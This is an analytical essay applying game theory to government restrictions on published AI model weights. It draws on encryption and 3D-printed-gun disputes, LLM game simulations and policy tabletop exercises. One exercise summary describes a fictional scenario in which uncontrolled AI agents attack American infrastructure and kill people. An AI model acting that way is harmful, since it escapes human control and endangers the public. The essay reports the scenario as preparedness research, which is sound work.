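A restriction is easier to justify when it can deter more future releases. With *d* at 0.9, it would be justified if it made each of the next two releases about 27 percentage points less likely. For an endless series of releases, a drop of 5 points in each would be enough. But both figures depend on the generous assumption that developers stay deterred without seeing any further enforcement.

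### Why a known last round removes the threat

If both sides know that the developer has exactly ten models it could release, the government's threat won't deter any of the releases. After the tenth, the government has no later release to discourage, so it has no reason to carry out the threat, and the developer releases the model. Since the tenth will be released anyway, carrying out the threat after the ninth would discourage nothing either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier model, so the developer releases all ten.

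Economists call this the chain-store paradox, after a story about a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one market after another. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) found the result disturbing because people would plausibly play differently, and thought that explaining their behaviour might require a theory of limited rationality.

Governments and developers rarely know which release will be the last in a dispute over AI, but they sometimes know when the dispute will end, for example because an emergency power is due to expire or a minister has announced a resignation. As that date approaches, developers have less reason to fear a restriction, unless they expect the next officials to be just as strict.

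When there is no known last round, deterrence becomes possible but not guaranteed. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, show that an endless version of the chain-store game has one equilibrium where the store would fight any competitor that entered, so none does, and another where every competitor enters and the store never fights. Which one occurs depends on what the players expect of one another.

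### How doubt restores it

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) solves the paradox by supposing that competitors see a small chance that the store prefers to fight. In the release game, a tough government would prefer restriction even for a single model, for instance because the public would blame it heavily for merely patching. An ordinary government prefers to adapt, but it can restrict to look tough.

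Rescaling the payoffs gives the release game the same structure as theirs, so their solution applies. The developer withholds the model as long as it thinks the chance that the government is tough is above 0.75^*n*, where *n* is the number of releases left, including the current one.

| Developer's estimate that the government is tough | Releases that must remain for it to withhold |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6 |
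| 5% | 11 |
| 1% | 17 |

A small doubt has this much effect because an ordinary government would also restrict early on. If it adapted even once, developers would know it was ordinary and would release everything from then on. Developers expect it to protect its reputation, so they don't test it. Near the end there are fewer releases left to prevent, so the reputation is worth less and developers start to risk a release.

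Suppose two releases remain and the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the government is tough. If ordinary governments always restricted, the developer would learn nothing from a restriction and would release the second model anyway. If they never did, a restriction would prove toughness, so an ordinary government could bluff by restricting, accepting a loss of 35 to prevent a loss of 75. In equilibrium, an ordinary government bluffs 22% of the time. The developer puts the overall chance of restriction at 53%, so it releases the first model. If a restriction follows, its estimate that the government is tough rises to 75%, and it withholds the second model 47% of the time, which is just often enough for the expected benefit of a bluff to match the loss of 35.

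Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result when competitors have a different doubt, that the store may follow a rule of always fighting. By their formula, a store that never gives in faces at most four tests if competitors think there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a rule and stay away once a fight is 25% likely. With the same starting chance, developers who hold back only once a restriction is 75% likely could test a government up to 24 times. Developers will need that much certainty if they gain a lot from releasing and lose little from a restriction, so a government facing them shouldn't expect one restriction to settle the matter.

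An impatient government can't build a reputation. Under Kreps and Wilson's conditions, an ordinary government in this example gives in at the first challenge if it weights each release less than about 32% as heavily as the one before.

### What developers learn from enforcement

Accepting losses to enforce a restriction gives a government a reputation for toughness only if an ordinary government might not have done the same. When the model is hosted and *s* is 1, any government in the example would restrict, because it gets −30 instead of −75, so developers learn nothing about its toughness. The June 2026 ban on Anthropic's hosted models is therefore poor evidence that Washington would restrict published weights, where enforcement is harder and does less good. Developers would learn much more from a restriction at *s* = 0.2, as long as they knew that the government was giving something up.

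Milgrom and Roberts show that a reputation is more valuable when it is used often. An agency that deals with thirty developers has more reason to enforce a rule against one of them at a loss than an agency that deals with two, provided the other developers hear about it.

In both models, a single failure to fight ends deterrence for good. That is probably too strict for real governments, because developers can often explain a retreat in other ways. After Washington backed off from restricting Kimi K3, for example, developers could attribute the decision to trade talks with Beijing and still expect a restriction once the talks ended. Lifting a ban after the developer has met the terms, as happened in June, also damages deterrence less than lifting it without getting anything in return.

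A government can lose its power to deter without backing down if its enforcement does too little to make release less attractive. Suppose the developer gets 20 from withholding the model and 10 from a restricted release. If it learns that hosts ignore half the orders, and a restricted release is therefore worth 30, it will release even when it is certain of a restriction. Officials who expect poor compliance may do better to leave developers unsure how well an order would work than to issue one that publicly fails.

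### Responsive regulation

A regulator can show that it is tough without going as far as restricting every model. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite propose that a regulator start with persuasion, raise the penalty each time a company refuses to cooperate, and lower it when the company does. They picture the measures as a pyramid, with advice and warnings at the base, fines and prosecution higher up, and loss of the company's licence at the top. Regulators would use advice and warnings most often, because companies that know they could lose their licence have a reason to settle early.

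Once weights are published, nobody can withdraw the model, so the government loses the usual top of the pyramid. It needs penalties that use something it still controls, such as public contracts or access to chips. Suppose it patches software as before and also bars the developer from public contracts, which costs the government 5 and the developer 35. The penalty is then worth imposing if *q* times *d* exceeds 0.07, compared with 0.47 for a restriction. The developer would withhold the model only if it thought the penalty at least 86% likely, up from 75%, but it would also have more reason to believe the threat.

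Lowering the penalty matters as much as raising it, because a government that never lifts its penalties encourages the releases it wants to stop. If the ban on contracts stayed in place whatever the developer did, the developer would get −15 from withholding its next model and 15 from releasing it.

This approach can fail because investigators may blame the wrong model for an attack, which is easy to do when many derivatives behave alike. Developers have less reason to withhold a model if officials sometimes punish them anyway. With the numbers above, once officials do this more than about 14% of the time, even certain punishment for a release no longer deters it.

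Mistakes are worse when both sides retaliate. Suppose Washington wrongly penalises a Chinese developer and Beijing responds with a penalty of its own. If both governments answered every penalty, the exchange would continue indefinitely. If each left one penalty in three unanswered, the mistake would lead to two further penalties on average. Forgiving more often would end such exchanges sooner, but would also weaken the deterrent against deliberate offences.

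**Slow replies deter less.** A developer gains from a release immediately, while the penalty may arrive much later. If the developer gives a penalty 10% less weight for every three months of delay, a penalty of 35 counts as 31.5 after three months, barely more than the 30 it gains by releasing instead of withholding. After six months the penalty counts as about 28, which doesn't deter the developer even if the penalty is certain to arrive. Moonshot launched two flagship models 99 days apart. At that pace, a regulator that took a year to act could be three models behind.

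If the developer is abroad, anonymous or uninterested in contracts, the government may have no penalty to raise. It can still make offers, ask the developer's own government to act, or put pressure on hosts. An analyst who calls a policy responsive should be able to name something this particular developer would lose by refusing.

### Holding out

Some disputes have no such steps. In a war of attrition, each side loses something every month but carries on because it hopes the other will give up first. Small concessions don't change what the other side does, because the dispute ends only when one side gives up.

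Suppose the government loses 2 and the developer loses 1 for each month the dispute continues, while winning is worth 30 to the government and 20 to the developer. The government will continue for another month only if it sees at least a 7% chance that the developer will give up during that month. The developer needs at least a 5% chance that the government will. In one equilibrium, the developer gives up at a rate of about 7% a month and the government at 5%, so the dispute lasts between eight and nine months on average. The government loses about 17 on average over that time, which offsets its 57% chance of winning 30, so its expected gain is zero. The developer's is also zero.

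In practice, each side is usually unsure how stubborn the other is. Kreps and Wilson study this case too, and find that it becomes a game of chicken. The longer one side holds out, the more the other suspects it will never give up. An ordinary player eventually gives up, but if both sides gain from the fight itself, it continues to the end of the game. To predict how long a dispute will last, an analyst should therefore look for a side that benefits from fighting, such as a campaign group that raises money from the dispute or a politician who wins votes from it.

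### The encryption dispute

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann published Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting messages, and copies soon spread abroad. American law then treated strong encryption as a weapon, so anyone who exported it needed a licence.

| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Customs officials open a criminal investigation of Zimmermann |
| 1995 | MIT Press sells PGP's source code as a printed book, which readers abroad can scan |
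| January 1996 | Prosecutors drop the investigation without bringing charges |
| Late 1996 | President Clinton moves most commercial encryption from the list of weapons to looser Commerce Department controls |
| January 2000 | The Commerce Department allows exports of most encryption products after a review, and lets people publish source code online if they notify the government |

Other people challenged the export rules in court. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a federal appeals court's opinion, reviews two of these lawsuits, each brought by a professor who wanted to publish encryption code. In 1999 one appeals court found that source code counted as expression when cryptographers used it to exchange ideas, but it later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In 2000 another appeals court ruled that the Constitution protects source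 code, but sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules could stand. The government was therefore relaxing its rules before any court had struck them down in a final ruling.

The dispute mostly looks like a war of attrition that the government lost. Copies were already abroad, foreign companies were selling their own encryption, and American software companies complained more loudly as online commerce grew. The government took one responsive step at the end of 1996, when it began letting companies export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. Few customers wanted such products, and the government later dropped the condition.

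The result has lasted for more than 25 years, so it counts as a settlement. But much of what officials had feared came true, since criminals and foreign governments can use encryption that American agencies can't easily break. The agencies adapted, for example by hacking into phones and computers to read messages before they're encrypted or after they're decrypted.

### The gun files

In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for making a plastic pistol, the Liberator, on a 3D printer. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days.

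| Date | Governments | Defense Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | The State Department demands removal under export rules | Takes the files down, but copies stay on file-sharing sites |
| 2015 to July 2018 | The State Department wins early rulings, then settles, allows publication and pays almost $40,000 | Sues |
| July to November 2018 | More than 20 state attorneys general challenge the settlement; New Jersey's also threatens to sue the company | Takes the files offline and posts them to customers on USB drives |
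| November 2018 to 2020 | New Jersey makes it a crime to give such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence | Returns online in 2020, with checks that exclude New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence |
| 2026 | An appeals court upholds the dismissal of the company's challenge to New Jersey's actions | Asks the Supreme Court to hear the case |

The State Department's spokeswoman said the department settled because the Justice Department expected to lose on free-speech grounds. The federal government's retreat largely ended the encryption dispute, but here its retreat brought in the states, which had their own laws and voters. An analyst who treated "the government" as one player would have wrongly predicted that the dispute would end in 2018.

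The courts have been slow. Eight years after the first lawsuit against New Jersey, no court has decided whether the state's law survives free-speech scrutiny. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes a standoff between two federal appeals courts, one of which wanted the case back in Texas while the other kept it in New Jersey. The Supreme Court ordered New Jersey to respond to the petition by 26 October. Edwards (2026) points out in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that a single justice can ask for such a response, so the order is little indication of whether the Court will take the case.

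Meanwhile, governments have tried to regulate more of what goes into making a gun at home. A 2022 federal rule requires companies that sell kits for untraceable guns to add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. In August 2026 a Texas judge declared the rule unconstitutional and blocked its enforcement against Defense Distributed for some products, according to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026). Several states, including California and New York, are now moving to restrict 3D printers themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*. Those restrictions could also affect hobbyists who have never printed a gun.

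Designers have spread out too. In 2019 some of them formed Deterrence Dispensed, a decentralised online group with no head office to sue. It later released the design for a semi-automatic gun that needs no regulated parts. The pressure on Defense Distributed may have encouraged them to form the group, but they might have done so anyway.

This fits a war of attrition between two tough sides. Defense Distributed says it exists to promote the right to bear arms, so it partly wants a public fight. New Jersey's officials have little reason to give up while untraceable guns worry their voters. Still, one part of the dispute has been stable since 2020, because the company bars unlicensed New Jersey residents from its files while it fights the law in court. This protects the company from prosecution but probably stops few determined people from getting the files, which the company says were downloaded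 millions of times.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Kimi K3's need for specialised chips gives governments a point of control that they lacked with PGP, an encryption program that ran on any home computer. PGP also fitted in a book, whereas Kimi K3 would fill about a billion pages. The states that want to restrict 3D printers are similarly trying to control hardware, but printers are cheap and common.

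Developers of leading AI models are also easier to deter than programmers or gun designers working at home. Most are large companies with customers, investors and another model on the way, so a penalty on the next release can hurt them. An AI model loses its commercial value much faster than a gun design, which can stay useful for decades without an update. But attackers can still use an old model wherever nobody has patched the flaws it exploits.

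The law may also treat model weights differently from cryptographic source code. Krause's opinion holds that American free-speech protection doesn't automatically cover code, and that anyone who claims it must show that the particular use of the code is expressive. A developer would probably find this harder to prove than a cryptographer would, because cryptographers read source code to learn from it and nobody reads billions of weights that way. But Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) notes that the ruling also improved technology companies' chances of protecting some code. The courts disagree about the test, and none of these cases concerned model weights.

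The biggest difference may be who benefits. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, so a powerful industry wanted the rules relaxed, and the public gained when they were. Many businesses want open-weight models too, but few need the abilities that make a model dangerous. Zimmermann couldn't have weakened PGP for criminals without weakening it for everyone, but a developer could remove some of a model's dangerous abilities and keep most of its customers, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

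### Signs to watch

| Sign | Evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalation** | | |
| Wider targets | Rules spread from one model to hosts, cloud companies or chips | Officials have found a better point of control and will stop there |
| Retaliation by other governments | Countermeasures that cite the restriction | A trade dispute that was already under way |
| Hurried releases | Shorter waits before publication and thinner safety reports | Developers have become faster at testing |
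| **Settlement** | | |
| Published thresholds | Officials or developers state which test results lead to which action, and then follow through | The threshold is so high that no model reaches it |
| Reciprocal steps | One side eases a measure after checking that the other has changed its conduct | Both had planned these steps anyway |
| Stable release practice | Several releases under the same rules, with no new threats | No model has yet been dangerous enough to test the rules |

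The order of events is often more informative than the number of signs. If a government widens its targets after a developer refuses to cooperate and narrows them after it agrees, the government is probably responding to the developer's choices, and the exchange may settle. If the government widens its targets whatever the developer does, the exchange looks more like a war of attrition.

In late 2026 there were signs of both escalation and settlement between Washington and the Chinese developers. DeepSeek had published thresholds and Moonshot had weakened its model's hacking skills, which could be one side of a reciprocal exchange. But Washington tightened its chip rules in November, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Chinese developers who had hoped restraint would earn them better treatment had little evidence that it did.

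The exchange has settled when it reaches an equilibrium, such as the one at *s* = 0.2 where the developer releases every model and the government always adapts. That arrangement could last for years without a threat or a lawsuit, though each release would still cause harm of 60. A quiet period doesn't necessarily mean the exchange has settled, because one side may just be waiting for a court ruling or an election.

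## Test the predictions with simulations and exercises

Predictions about whether an exchange will settle depend on the payoffs, most of which have so far been invented. They also assume that the players find their best moves and that the analyst has listed every move they might make. An analyst can test how much the payoffs matter by solving the game again with other numbers. Simulations can show what happens when players copy one another or react to wording instead of calculating their best moves. People who play the game in an exercise may make moves the analyst never thought of.

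### Change the assumptions

The analyst should start by solving the game again under different assumptions, because this takes little effort. The analyst first writes down the predictions so that nobody can quietly adjust them later, then varies each payoff over a plausible range, changes who moves first, adds a player that the original game left out, and records which predictions still hold.

The two-government example illustrates this with two games, in both of which restriction costs 30. In the spillover game, one government's restriction reduces harm in both countries. In the displacement game, restrictions work only if both governments impose them. The table shows tests of four predictions. The tests vary the cost of restriction from 20 to 40, let one government see the other's choice before making its own, and add a third country whose hosts let attackers cause a tenth of the harm that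 joint restriction would otherwise prevent.

| Prediction | Cost from 20 to 40 | One government moves first | Third country added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover: both adapt | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Spillover: both would do better by restricting together | Fails above 35 | Survives | Fails |
| Displacement: both may get stuck adapting | Survives | Fails | Survives |
| Displacement: both may restrict | Fails above 35 | Survives | Fails |

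In the spillover game, a government gains 25 by adapting instead of restricting, and adapting stays the better choice unless restriction costs less than 5. The claim that both governments would do better by restricting together is much more fragile, because each gets −70 if both restrict and −75 if both adapt. With the third country in the game, joint restriction averts 54 units of harm instead of 60. Each government then gets −76 from joint restriction, so both would do better by adapting.

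In the displacement game, the second government prefers to join a restriction once it sees the first impose one, so letting one government move first prevents the outcome in which neither restricts.

So an analyst could predict fairly confidently that neither government will impose restrictions in the spillover game. Before advising them to negotiate a joint ban, the analyst would need much better estimates of what the ban would cost and where attackers could go.

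Changing one assumption at a time can be misleading because two changes may cancel each other out. If restriction lowers the payoff by 20 and the game also includes the third country, joint restriction has a payoff of −66 and is worthwhile again. A prediction can also pass every test because all versions of the game share a mistake, such as treating each government as one person.

### Players who copy success

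In evolutionary game theory, players copy others who are doing better instead of calculating their best move, and the analyst looks at which strategies become common. This suits large groups whose members can watch one another, such as small hosting companies, better than it suits the US and Chinese governments, which have no large group of similar governments to copy.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) was an early application to AI. It models a race in which careless developers work faster than careful ones but may suffer a disaster. If careless developers work 1.5 times as fast in a short race for a large prize, developers as a group do better by being careful when the chance of disaster is above 33%, but careful behaviour spreads by itself only above 78%. Regulation helps between those two figures, but it changes nothing above 78% and makes the group worse off below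 33%.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to regulators, developers, users and commentators such as journalists. Developers choose whether to make their products safe, regulators choose whether to pay for effective enforcement, and commentators choose whether to pay for a proper investigation. Users either follow the commentators' advice or never adopt the technology.

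Their main simulations have 100 members in each group. At each step, one member compares its payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. If the other's payoff is 1 higher, the chance of switching is about 52%, compared with 50% if the payoffs are equal. Strategies with higher payoffs therefore tend to spread, but chance also affects which strategies spread.

When commentators always report accurately on developers, developers make safe products even without effective regulators, because users avoid unsafe products. When commentators report on regulators instead, effective enforcement usually lasts unless it is very expensive. But if commentators have little to gain from being right or to lose from being wrong, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

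This is a good reason to consider adding journalists and independent testers to the release game. But the result depends on users avoiding unsafe products, and a report that an open-weight model is good at hacking might attract people who want to misuse it. The victims of an attack also can't protect themselves by declining to use the model.

### Language models as players

Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the game. Each game lasted one round, the players couldn't communicate, and the same language model played all four roles.

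When commentators investigated developers, the artificial regulators skipped effective enforcement, as the theory predicted. This was an easy test, at least with the payoffs in the sample prompt, because skipping effective enforcement gives the regulator a higher payoff whatever the others do. The regulators still mostly skipped it when commentators investigated them instead, contrary to the theory's prediction. GPT-4o's commentators also paid for accurate information more often than Mistral's, although both faced the same payoffs.

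Wording may explain some of these differences. The researchers called the choices "Option A" and "Option B" because different language models might interpret a word like "trust" differently, but they left testing this to future work. Their sample prompt may also have caused confusion. It first describes the regulator as either trusting developers or requiring verification, but in the payoffs that follow, Option A is effective enforcement. A language model that matched the options to the description in order would have mistaken Option A for trusting developers.

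An analyst can test for this by having a language model play the government in the release game many times, with the payoffs fixed at *s* = 0.2. Some runs call the choices "restrict" and "adapt", others call them "Option A" and "Option B", and half of each reverse the order. If the share of runs in which the model chooses to restrict changes, the wording or the order caused it. The simulation would then be poor evidence of what officials will do, though it might suggest a phrase worth testing on people.

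### A model that nobody uses

Researchers can also use language models' past choices to estimate payoffs and then solve the game themselves. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart used about 80,000 games that 13 language models had played for a separate benchmark. The games contain 587,000 decisions across 1,320 settings. In some games, two players divide a sum of money. In others, they haggle over a price, or a seller tries to persuade a buyer that a product is good.

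The researchers then imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who each choose a language model to act for them. A regulator sets the rules, such as whether the players may exchange messages and how many rounds they play, and tries to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible. When a new model becomes available, everyone chooses again. The researchers took every set of two to twelve of the 13 models and added each missing model in turn. This gave 53,079 release comparisons for each type of game and each of the regulator's aims.

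In the main example, Alice and Bob divide a sum of money, and the regulator wants the split to be fair. Four models are available at first, and then Alice releases a fifth, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| | Alice uses | Bob uses | Alice gets | Bob gets | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After it, under the old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
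| After it, under the new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, neither player knows how much delay hurts the other. If the regulator kept those rules after Gemini 1.5 Pro was released, Alice would switch to it and Bob would do badly. The regulator therefore changes the rules so that both players know this. Under the new rules, neither player wants to use Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Alice is better off than before its release and Bob is worse off. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. The regulator was still right to change the rules, because Bob would have done even worse under the old ones.

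The effect accounted for up to about 30% of the cases where a release helped one player and hurt the other. About half of all releases, whether or not they showed this effect, left the regulator with outdated rules, so a government that never revisits its policy will often have the wrong one.

The effect became more common when the regulator could ban one model. Its share of these cases rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining games where the regulator wanted fairness, and it also rose in every other combination of game and aim. With four models and eight sets of rules, the regulator has eight options without this power and 40 with it, so a new release has more ways to change which option is best. When the regulator could ban many models, the effect eventually became less common.

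The regulator can always choose to remove nothing, so the power to ban never lowers the best fairness score it can reach. However, that power makes it more common for a model nobody uses to shift money from one player to the other.

These are bargaining and trading games, so they don't test whether any model can hack a network or help make a weapon. All 13 models date from February 2025 or earlier. The 53,079 comparisons reuse those same models, so they provide much less evidence than 53,079 independent comparisons would. Nobody in the study decides whether a release is worthwhile, so the study can't show that a developer would release a model to change the rules.

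The study's bans also work perfectly, as if *s* were always 1. If the weights were published, some players would keep using the banned model, and the regulator would have to account for that when choosing its rules.

### People as players

Simulated players can only choose from the moves that researchers give them, while people can suggest new ones. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. The research institute RAND runs two-hour exercises in which officials and analysts advise a fictional US president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) report on two of the scenarios.

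*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar exercise that RAND's European branch ran with Britain's AISI and the Canadian institute Mila. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative held at the Munich Security Conference.

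| Exercise | Participants | Scenario | Were the weights public at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 games, usually with 8–12 players | Two governments and two companies race to build advanced AI | No, the race was still under way |
| Robot Insurgency | 50 people in four runs | AI agents attack American infrastructure | Unclear |
| Viral Uplift | 119 people in ten runs | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic | Unclear |
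| RAND Europe | 15–20 senior officials in each of three countries | Criminals use a state-backed model for cyberattacks | No, but an open-weight rival appears halfway through |
| Munich | 14 senior leaders and experts | Extremists design a virus with AI tools | Unclear |

None of the five clearly began with the weights of a dangerous model already public. RAND Europe's exercise came closest. German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members dealing with FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer their own government had funded. In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer. In the release game, this is like lowering *s* from 1 to 0.2, because attackers who lose one model can switch to the other.

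The officials also faced a loss that the release game leaves out, because acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. If that loss lowers the payoff from restriction by 20, restriction is worthwhile only when *s* exceeds 0.75, rather than 0.55. The officials also spent time arguing over whether the attacks were a national crisis, and afterwards wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance.

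In the Robot Insurgency exercises, players first learned that a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was behind it. Those who suspected China wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's help in containing it. The government couldn't easily do both. A week later in the scenario, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

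The release game assumes the government knows which model is causing the harm. Suppose there is only a 60% chance that attackers are using the model it might restrict. Restriction then averts 60*s* on average instead of 100*s*, so it beats adaptation only if *s* exceeds about 0.92. Adaptation is no less effective if patches work whichever model the attackers use. The players similarly listed stronger defences for critical infrastructure among the measures worth taking whoever was responsible.

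The other exercises suggest further additions. Players in Intelligence Rising repeatedly stole one another's model weights, so withholding a model may not keep it out of circulation. In the Munich scenario, the extremists posed as a biotechnology startup to buy synthetic DNA and equipment. An analyst studying a model with dangerous biological skills should therefore add the suppliers as players, because they can still check their customers after the weights are public.

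Players in Viral Uplift debated whether to restrict AI models or go after the groups that might misuse them. The release game should probably include the second option, because it doesn't depend on recalling any files.

### How far to trust an exercise

The players may not resemble the people who would make the real decisions. Only 17 of the 50 participants in the Robot Insurgency exercises were current or former government officials, and one run had just one official among its 12 participants. Everyone in the RAND exercises played for the government, so no developer or host could refuse an order or make a counteroffer. Intelligence Rising has company teams, but its findings draw on the experience of its facilitators, who may remember best what they expected to see.

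RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of such exercises. More runs help only if the exercise is designed to answer the right question, though, and RAND's Rich Girven describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction. A group can produce an excellent list of missing equipment without showing what a government would choose.

An exercise to test the release game would start on the day after publication, with separate teams for the home government, the developer, a hosting company and a foreign government. Each team would get a private note on what it stands to gain and lose, and could propose any move within its powers. The analyst would seal the predictions beforehand. One prediction is that the government will adapt if its advisers estimate *s* at 0.2 and restrict if they estimate it at 0.7. Different groups should play these two versions, so that nobody guesses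 what has changed.

A few runs can't prove much, because government teams that chose by coin toss would match the prediction in four runs out of four one time in 16. The players' reasons are often more useful than the score. For example, a government team might restrict at *s* = 0.2, contrary to the prediction. If the players misread their note, the analyst should rewrite the note and run the exercise again. If they feared that voters would blame them for only patching software, the analyst should add that blame to the payoffs and check whether it could plausibly exceed 35, the amount needed to make restriction their best choice.
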